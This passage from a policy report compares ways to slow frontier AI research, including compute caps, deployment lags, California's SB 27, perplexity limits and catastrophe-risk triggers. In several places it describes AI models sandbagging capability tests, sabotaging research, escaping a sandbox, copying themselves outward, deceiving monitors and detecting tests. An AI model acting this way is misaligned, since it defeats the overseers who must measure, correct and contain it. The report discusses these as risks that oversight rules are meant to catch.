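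Larsen and Dean would count such training instead of banning it. In their example, 2% of the company's compute serves customers but produces output that the company trains on, so they add that 2% to the 64% already counted as capabilities and report 66%. Counting is less disruptive than a ban, but it measures how long the chips ran, not how useful the data were, and a small amount of very good data could help a lot.

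A company could also label capabilities research as something else, or do it on chips outside the audited total. On the website for their proposal, Larsen and Dean rank these among their biggest worries, because they can happen without anyone deliberately lying. Staff who need to meet a target may interpret every borderline case in the company's favour. Larsen and Dean propose that each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had placed outside the cap, and state that it was not using either loophole.

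They concede that their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have much more reason to cheat. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. In the square-root example, research would then run at 57% of its original speed instead of 48%, so the cap would still have most of its effect.

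Companies would also become more efficient without breaking any rule. Even if all their compute served customers, engineers would keep finding ways to run models with less of it. Under a 15% cap, methods that made each chip four times as productive would let a company do about as much research as it did before with 60% of its compute. The cap would slow the search for these methods, because testing them takes compute, but a fixed cap would still restrict research less over time.

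Lifland and colleagues would respond by measuring how capable the companies' models are, including unreleased ones, and tightening the limits if progress was too fast. They suggest using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on the same tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. They could also have AI systems search the company's research for signs that it had trained models to do badly.

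Leicht's criticism applies most strongly to a fixed percentage that companies report themselves. Chips are easy to count, but it is much harder to know what they are being used for. The fixes help, but nearly all of them need auditors who can see almost everything inside a company, so input limits lose much of the simplicity that made them attractive.

### Why most of the delay comes early

Even if every company obeyed, most of the delay from a constant cap would come early. Suppose that at full speed AI would take 12 months to be able to do all AI research, and another 3 months to become far more capable than any human expert. At 48% of full speed, the first stage would take 25 months and the second about 6, so the cap would add 13 months to the first stage but only about 3 to the second.

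Lifland and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in their design, because they would rather have the extra time late, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI could do more to help with safety research and government. One answer is to tighten the cap as AI improves. Another is the Institute for Progress's proposal to move resources away from automated research only after that research crosses a risk threshold.

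Waiting is also risky, because a government might change its mind, or companies might pass even more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached the first. Starting early lets officials learn how to run a slowdown while mistakes matter less. It could also give companies time to improve their security, so that China would have only weaker models to steal in the meantime.

The early stage may also be nearly over. In August 2026 the project's forecasters gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for fully automated software engineering. By December all the contributors' medians in *Analyzing SB 27* were in 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone. If these forecasts are right, a cap starting in January 2027 would take effect just before the period that most worries the forecasters, and the bigger risk is that it comes too late.

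Lifting a cap could also be dangerous, because the company would still have its chips. In the example, it could raise its research compute from 15% to 64% almost at once, or by more if it had bought chips in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues worry about this mainly for long international agreements, during which a lot of compute could accumulate. A domestic slowdown would probably be too short for the problem to grow as large.

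Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap to be about as good as a rule that makes companies wait before using their newest models in research, or slightly better. They would prefer both, because the cap takes effect immediately and slows research most early on, while the delay has more effect once AI is doing most of the research.

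## Delaying the use of new models in AI research

A deployment lag, also called a waiting period, bars a company from using a new model to help build the next one until a set time has passed. The company may still train and test the model and sell it to customers immediately. Under a compute cap alone, the company could have its newest model do all the research that the cap allows.

If a company finished a model on 1 March under a 90-day waiting period, customers could use it to write software from the first day, and the company's staff could run safety tests on it. But staff who wanted an AI agent to design a training experiment would have to use an older model until 30 May.

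Lifland and colleagues, who included a lag among their proposals in August 2026, give a safety reason for it in addition to slowing development. A model that does AI research might sabotage the work or train its successor to share its goals, and a lag would delay when a model capable of this could try. The public would also get access to each model before its developer used it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

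### Lags, freezes and bans

Lifland and Dean define a lag of X months in two ways. A company could be limited to models that are at least X months old, or to models no more capable than the ones it had X months ago. Under the age rule, a company could not use a small, cheap model that it trained last week, even if that model was weaker than last year's best. The capability rule would allow this, but someone would have to measure the capabilities of both models.

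A freeze bars researchers from using any model above a fixed level of capability. Under a lag, the models they may use keep improving, though later than they otherwise would, whereas under a freeze those models stay the same while the best models move further ahead. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every 4 months, then after one year of a freeze at today's level, the best models could handle tasks 8 times longer than researchers' models could, and after two years, 64 times longer. Lifland and colleagues think one country could keep such a freeze only if it set the level fairly high.

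The strictest version bans all AI help in research. No one would need to argue about a model's age or ability, but the ban would change the daily work of nearly everyone at a company like Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. Lifland and colleagues call the ban the extreme case and say a single country could sustain a lag more easily.

Any of these rules could restrict customers' use of the model for AI research as well as the company's own. Lifland and Dean call such a rule "uniform." It is harder to evade, because the developer could not ask another firm to do the research with its new model. But someone would have to monitor how customers use the model, and many of them write software unrelated to AI research.

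### From nine months to 14 days

Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of perhaps 9 months. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a much shorter waiting period as one of five principles for legislation. The period would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, though a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

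Amodei wanted a principled line between ordinary and dangerous uses of AI in research. For years, companies have used AI to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. Full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part or understands the work, is at the other extreme. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it. A waiting period would make companies wait at least two months before using a new model to work on a successor, without forbidding any kind of research.

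Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each version would gain. The estimates cover two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that can do all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
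| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay to the later milestone is longer than the waiting period because several models in a row have to wait. Gould and Bostock calculated a similar delay of four months for a 60-day wait. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

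Anthropic also put off a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. The company could keep improving its methods in the meantime. By this estimate, a short wait for every model achieves more than a longer delay to a single training run. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice, but wants a period longer than 90 days.

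### Why a lag matters most when progress is fast

A fixed lag holds researchers back by more when models are improving quickly. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every d months, a model that is L months old can complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4 months, a new model can complete tasks about 4.8 times as long as a 9-month-old model can. For example, if the new model could complete a 10-hour task, the old one could complete a task of about 2 hours. The table gives this ratio for other delays and doubling times.

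| Age of the model | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

Progress already seems to be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range: 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If doubling times fell from 4 months to 2, the effect of a 9-month lag would grow from a factor of 4.8 to about 23 without any change in the law.

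The factor of 512 is unrealistic, because progress would probably never become that fast if researchers had to work with such old models. Research would also slow by much less than these factors suggest. People can divide a long task into shorter ones for an older model or do part of it themselves, and they still have all their compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, halving the total labour of people and AI would reduce research to 68% of its original speed, and cutting that labour by 90% would reduce it to 28%.

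A lag burdens companies little if progress stays slow, but holds progress back more strongly if it becomes very fast. Lifland and colleagues think this could persuade people who doubt that AI research will accelerate uncontrollably to support the proposal.

### How to run a waiting period

A company could get around a rule for models with "significantly greater capabilities" by improving its model in small steps, none of them significant, and using each new version in research immediately. Ten improvements of 5% each would make a model about 63% better by whatever measure the regulator used.

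*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. If the threshold were 15%, the third 5% improvement would cross it, and that model would have to wait. A developer that wrongly said its model was below the threshold would face a penalty.

During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact numbers. The developer then tests that copy for a fixed number of days before using it for anything else inside the company. Because any change to the model produces a different fingerprint, the developer could not register one version early and use another. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some faults, such as those that appear only in long tasks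 or when many agents work together, take longer to find in more capable models.

Training would continue during the wait, because stopping it would give developers a reason to submit fewer copies for testing and would let unused methods accumulate. In an emergency, such as a need to counter a model that was already causing harm, the auditor could release one named copy early, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the decision. This version also stops the company from using the model for ordinary office work during the wait. That makes it a greater burden on the company than Amodei's version, but leaves the auditor fewer borderline cases to judge.

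Rules that restrict only research need auditors who can judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. They could easily tell that an agent rewriting training code is doing AI research and that one fixing the payroll system is not. An agent that makes the company's data centre run more efficiently is harder to classify, because the saved compute could go to training. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to make these judgments with some trial and error. They would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

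Enforcing a lag would also require the audited compute reports that Lifland proposed, because companies could otherwise run new models on unmonitored chips. This makes the rule much less simple than it first appears, since regulators would have to do more than count days.

### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

Compute caps and waiting periods spread delay differently across successive models. Suppose each model builds the next twice as fast as its predecessor did, so that at full speed four models take 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months to build their successors. A compute cap that halves the speed of research doubles each of these times. A 60-day waiting period adds about 2 months before each model can start work on the next.

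| Months to produce | Full speed | Compute cap | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second model | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Third model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth model | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 15 | 13.5 |

The cap gains more time overall, but more than half of that time comes before the first model is finished. For the fourth model, the cap adds only half a month, while the wait adds two months. Real waits would gain less because staff would continue working with older models. But if AI researchers could eventually produce a new generation in days, even a short wait would limit the number of generations in a year.

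This is why Lifland and Dean would like to have both. They prefer caps only slightly, so they think supporters should push for whichever is clearly more feasible politically. They also say their preference may well change.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagrees and would rather block internal use than reallocate compute. Lifland and Dean compare the two rules on their own, but they say Hubinger mostly discusses blocking internal use as part of a system of risk assessments. A block fits such a system well. If assessors find that a model has tried to deceive its developers, they can keep it out of research for as long as necessary while the company uses other models. A compute cap slows work with safe and unsafe models alike. But a block depends on the accuracy of the assessment, while a fixed waiting period or a cap still gains time if the assessors miss something.

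Tadepalli favours limits on compute because compute explains much of Anthropic's recent speedup, and a lag would not limit compute directly. But if companies add compute because AI has made their researchers more productive, a lag would also give them less reason to keep adding it. And as AI does more of the research, restricting which models may do it should matter more.

### California's SB 27

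On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose both a compute cap and a deployment lag from 1 April 2027. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, which leaves lawmakers less than three months to pass the bill in time.

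Lifland and colleagues have analysed the bill in detail. They support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they also list many faults in it. The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that meets two conditions:

- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- It has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay.

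Such a company could use only a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would also have to wait before using a new frontier model in that research. The wait would start from the last change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so further training would restart it. During the wait, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

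The bill does not yet give the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait, and its effect will depend largely on both. The text would allow a wait of 14 days or 9 months, and a cap so high that no company would have to change anything. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill could gain about a year.

From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. Companies would also have to publish reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work.

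Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order a company to stop a violation, and fines could reach $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, little more than a third of the smallest research budget the bill covers. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a rate of 0.1% would raise the fine to $50 million a day, or about $18 billion over a year. The bill includes no criminal penalties.

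### Loopholes in SB 27

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest loophole is that the cap and the lag cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could train a new model just below that threshold and use it in research the same day.

This matters partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the lag allows a company to use an older model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If better methods have since made training five times as efficient, the company could match that model with 10^25 FLOP. Any further gain in efficiency would give it a better model than the lag was supposed to allow. Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably already improving fast enough for this to happen with a lag of several months. If companies could also experiment on such models, they would escape the cap as well.

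They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it from the lag requirement need not burden small companies, since the bill would still apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year. But only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards that $1 billion, so a company that moved enough of its research to smaller models might no longer be covered by the bill.

A large developer could also get around the lag by letting someone else do the research. A startup could use the developer's new model for AI research on the day of its release, and none of the work would count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results. A uniform lag would prevent this but would require policing customers. California could instead forbid large developers to buy or use research that others had done with their newest models. This would leave most customers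 alone, but violations might be hard to prove in court.

The bill also lets each company choose how to count its computing operations. A company with several kinds of chip could choose the method and assign the chips to make its research share look as small as possible. Independent checks of the reports would begin on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. If another California bill, AB 1, also passed, it would place outside evaluators inside the companies, who might notice violations sooner.

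Lifland and colleagues are as worried that the bill will do too little, too late as they are about the 10^25 exemption. Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, one month after the limits would start.

### Support and opposition

The California Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta formally co-sponsor SB 27, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have endorsed it a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because AI research is speeding up so quickly.

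Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict also welcomed it. Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI spoke in favour, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called SB 27 and AB 1 urgent and hoped that Google would support them. They spoke for themselves, and their employers may disagree. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon supported other parts of SB 27 but worried about its limits on the share of compute.

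The bill's cap and lag would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not to startups. This makes it hard to argue that the bill would protect the biggest companies from competition, an objection Mowshowitz expects from opponents. The bill is more likely to push research towards smaller companies, where California would have less control over it.

Some California lawmakers want to go further. SB 11, introduced on the same day, would impose an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A bill that lets companies keep training and selling models may look like a compromise by comparison.

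Congress could stop all of these proposals. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins only on 3 January 2027. But if it became law in its current form, it could block SB 27's cap and waiting period during the years their supporters designed them for.

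## Setting the conditions that start and end a slowdown

SB 27's limits would begin on 1 April 2027, whatever AI could do by then. A fixed date is simple, but lawmakers must choose it in advance, and the danger may arrive earlier or later than they expect. Many other proposals would wait for a trigger, which is a measurement, finding or event that puts a restriction into force. The main candidates depend on quite different information:

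| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability measure | A model passes an agreed test score | Fast progress, before any harm | Abilities outside the test, and the quality of safeguards |
| Risk estimate | Assessors put the chance of a catastrophe above an agreed level | Danger from capable models and weak safeguards together | Anything the assessors do not know about |
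| Incident | A model escapes from its test environment | Faults that nobody predicted | Faults that nobody notices, or a first failure that is already a catastrophe |
| Breakout time | A developer could build dangerous AI within two years | Danger while there is still time to respond | Sudden breakthroughs and hidden projects |

Any of these could start any restriction, from a short waiting period to a full pause.

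### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a capability trigger in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that companies should keep building smarter AI but accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

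They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If p1, p2, … pn are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1/p1 × 1/p2 × … × 1/pn)^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens. Its perplexity would be (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 here. They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

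Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, skill at prediction is a good guide to how far AI has advanced. Under his proposal, companies would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, says the tools they would need include, for example, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

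According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki also published OpenAI's own log-perplexity scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies that wanted to set a limit above 0.70 would have to agree on it soon.

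A perplexity limit also avoids the problem with SB 27's 10^25 FLOP threshold, which companies could stay under by training more efficiently. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, but a trigger set at 10^26 FLOP would have missed them. A perplexity limit would detect improvements in pretraining whether they came from better methods or more chips.

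### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

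| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss therefore shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too.

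The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI, which created the index, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The comparison is only approximate because, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version adds many internal tests and its scores do not exactly match the public ones.

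Companies could also make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick easily, but there are probably subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch those, and perhaps train the model further to check for hidden ability. Even then, they might disagree about what counts as cheating, for instance if a company began training its models to predict several tokens at once.

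Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. It has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

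### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if companies put all their effort into the unrestricted stages.

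OpenAI's history suggests that a limit might do even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would still have allowed much of that progress.

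Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and companies that accepted it could then add further limits. They would prefer other designs, including limits on research into better pretraining methods.

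Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, test whether it can evade safety monitors, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. These measurements would have caught o3, but a company can make them only after training the model. Perplexity can be measured earlier, and Kaplan agrees that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Perplexity could therefore give an early warning, and test results from the finished model could determine whether a restriction begins.

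Any capability limit also has to be set at the right level. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so it is risky to assume that models will stay safe until, say, 0.70. Companies could instead set the first limit at the level of today's best models and raise it only when their monitoring improved. This would suit Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down now, but people who think current models are manageable would be harder to persuade.

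### Estimating the risk of a catastrophe

Capability scores leave out safeguards. A company with good security and monitoring might safely run a model that would be dangerous elsewhere. A risk estimate can take both capabilities and safeguards into account, and a government could restrict development when the estimate rose above an agreed level.

The AI Futures Project has used a figure of about 1% per company per month for the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. That may sound low, but it adds up. Three companies running this risk for 18 months would accumulate 3 × 18 = 54 company-months. The chance of at least one takeover would be

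1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The result depends heavily on the monthly figure and on how long the period lasts:

| Monthly risk per company | Total over 18 months | Total over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 42% |
| 1% | 42% | 66% |
| 3% | 81% | 96% |

A slowdown would make the dangerous period longer. If the period doubled from 18 to 36 months and the monthly risk stayed at 1%, the total risk would rise from about 17% to about 30%. In this example, a slowdown reduces the total risk only if it cuts the monthly risk by about half or more. Supporters expect a large cut because models would gain dangerous abilities more slowly and safety researchers would have longer to work on each generation. But a company that kept using a dangerous model for longer without making it safer would add to the risk.

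The calculation also assumes that each company's risk is independent of the others', but the companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all three could only fail together, the total risk over 18 months would be 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%.

Nobody can check a figure like 1% against experience the way an insurer can check the risk of house fires. Even if the figure were exactly right, there would be a 58% chance of no takeover in those 18 months, so 18 months without one would be weak evidence that the figure was too high. Any estimate has to rest on judgement, informed by tests, incidents and knowledge of how a company works.

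The companies have most of this knowledge but lose money if the estimate is high. Outside assessors have less reason to play down the risk but depend on the companies for evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access and could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it.

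METR was studying how much AI had already sped up research at one company, which should be easier than forecasting a takeover. If experts with this much access are so uncertain, one assessor might put the risk of a takeover at 0.5% a month and another at 2%, and a company's right to continue could depend on which of them the government hired. Several assessors could make separate estimates and publish their reasons, and a high estimate from any of them could lead to an investigation. The choice of assessor would then matter less, though they could all share the same blind spots.

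Simpler measurements can help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. A government could also use such measurements as triggers on their own, for example by restricting a company whose agents were doing more and more research with less and less oversight.

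### Waiting for an incident

A slowdown can start after an incident, such as a model escaping or attacking another computer system. People can see that something has gone wrong even if they disagree about what future models will do. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for training. Incidents can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for.

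Relying on incidents to trigger a slowdown is dangerous if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Someone also has to notice the incident, and a model that can deceive its monitors may cause one that nobody sees. A company that has to stop every time it reports a problem has a reason to look less carefully for problems, or to describe a model's escape as a minor software fault. Mandatory reporting rules, such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act, would help only with problems that a company had found.

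Counting incidents can be misleading too. If a company runs ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to escape, it will have five times as many escapes even though its agents have become safer. A trigger based on minor incidents would therefore have to adjust for how much the agents are used. A single severe incident, such as an agent copying itself to computers outside the company, should be enough to trigger a slowdown.

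### The "AI breakout time" proposal

The fourth trigger is based on an idea from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from being able to build a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same reasoning to AI. Restrictions would begin well before a model was dangerous, once a skilled and well-funded team could get from permitted AI to dangerous AI faster than inspectors could be sure of catching them. Dangerous AI here means AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack.

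This trigger covers a risk that an ordinary capability limit can miss. A model may be harmless itself yet so useful for AI research that a secret project could use it to build a dangerous successor within months. It is easy to overestimate how long this would take, because better AI speeds up the remaining work. If that work would take 24 months at today's speed, but the speed doubles every 6 months, the project would need only about 11.5 months.

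The proposal's target is a breakout time of two to three years, partly because an estimated three years might turn out to be one year. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips as well as models, for example by letting a company with fewer chips have a stronger model. If someone leaked a method that made training much cheaper, regulators could lower the permitted level of capability.

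Estimating the time left is much harder for AI than for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but nobody knows how much work remains before AI can improve itself without help. By many estimates, less than two or three years remain, so the trigger would already have been met. The proposed solution is to destroy the weights of some existing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6. Governments would find that hard to justify on such an uncertain estimate, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded, which are only six to eight months behind the leaders, according to the proposal.

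### False alarms and short first steps

Even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are real.

If every alarm led to a six-month stop, the 49 safe models would be delayed by a total of 294 months. Developers would come to resent the test, and officials might start to ignore it, which would let through 18 dangerous models.

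A better response to a first alarm is a short measure that officials can easily reverse. For instance, they could bar the company from using the model in its own research for two weeks while other evaluators test it in a different way. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and only 2 or 3 of the 49 safe ones. About 87% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous, which is a much stronger basis for a six-month stop. Restrictions on the safe models would total about 39 months instead of 294.

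The second test would also wrongly clear about two dangerous models, in addition to the two the first test missed. Officials could reduce this risk by more closely monitoring released models that had failed one test. If both tests shared a weakness, such as models being able to detect when they were being tested, repeating the test would add much less confidence.

The right first step also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of models were dangerous instead of 2%, about 82% of alarms from the same single test would be correct, and a longer first restriction would make more sense. Waiting two weeks for more evidence is no use if a model is already attacking other systems.

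### What would end a restriction

A restriction also needs conditions for ending it. Anthropic recognised this in its June essay, but Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, criticised the company for not proposing any. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn asks what alignment researchers would have to achieve before a pause could end, how well people would have to understand what happens inside the models, and which institutions would have to exist. Hahn argues that without such conditions, a pause only defers the problem.

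Hahn misread the essay as a call for a worldwide pause, as Fortune had. The criticism still applies to a pause button, because companies and governments will be reluctant to press one if nobody has told them how they could end the pause.

The simplest way to end a slowdown is to set an end date in advance. Everyone can see when a 90-day restriction ends, and it cannot become permanent unnoticed. But companies may wait for it to expire, and the danger may be just as great when it does.

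Other proposals require evidence of safety. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that development should resume only when provably safe AI can be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a pause might make AI taboo, so that people never receive its benefits. PauseAI replies that clear conditions for resuming would prevent this. But its own condition offers little reassurance, because nobody knows whether such a proof is possible, so the pause could last indefinitely.

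A more practical approach is to match the evidence required to lift a restriction to the reason it was imposed. If a company stopped because an agent had escaped, it could restart once it had fixed the fault and outside evaluators had tried and failed to repeat the escape. If it stopped because people could no longer monitor its models, it would have to show that its monitoring worked.

Such a test would need many attempts. Suppose the rule is that a monitor must miss fewer than 1% of a model's attempts to hide what it is doing. A monitor that missed exactly 1% would have a 0.99^n chance of catching all of n attempts, which falls below 5% at about 300 attempts. Evaluators would therefore need that many without a miss to be reasonably confident that the monitor meets the limit. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. The attempts would also have to resemble what a model might really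 do, which is hard to arrange when the model may be better at deception than the people testing it.

The standard for ending a restriction should usually be stricter than the one for starting it. If a company had to stop whenever its monitors missed more than 5% of attempts and could resume once the rate fell below 5%, small variations between tests could make it stop and start repeatedly. Requiring a miss rate below 1% before it resumed would prevent this.

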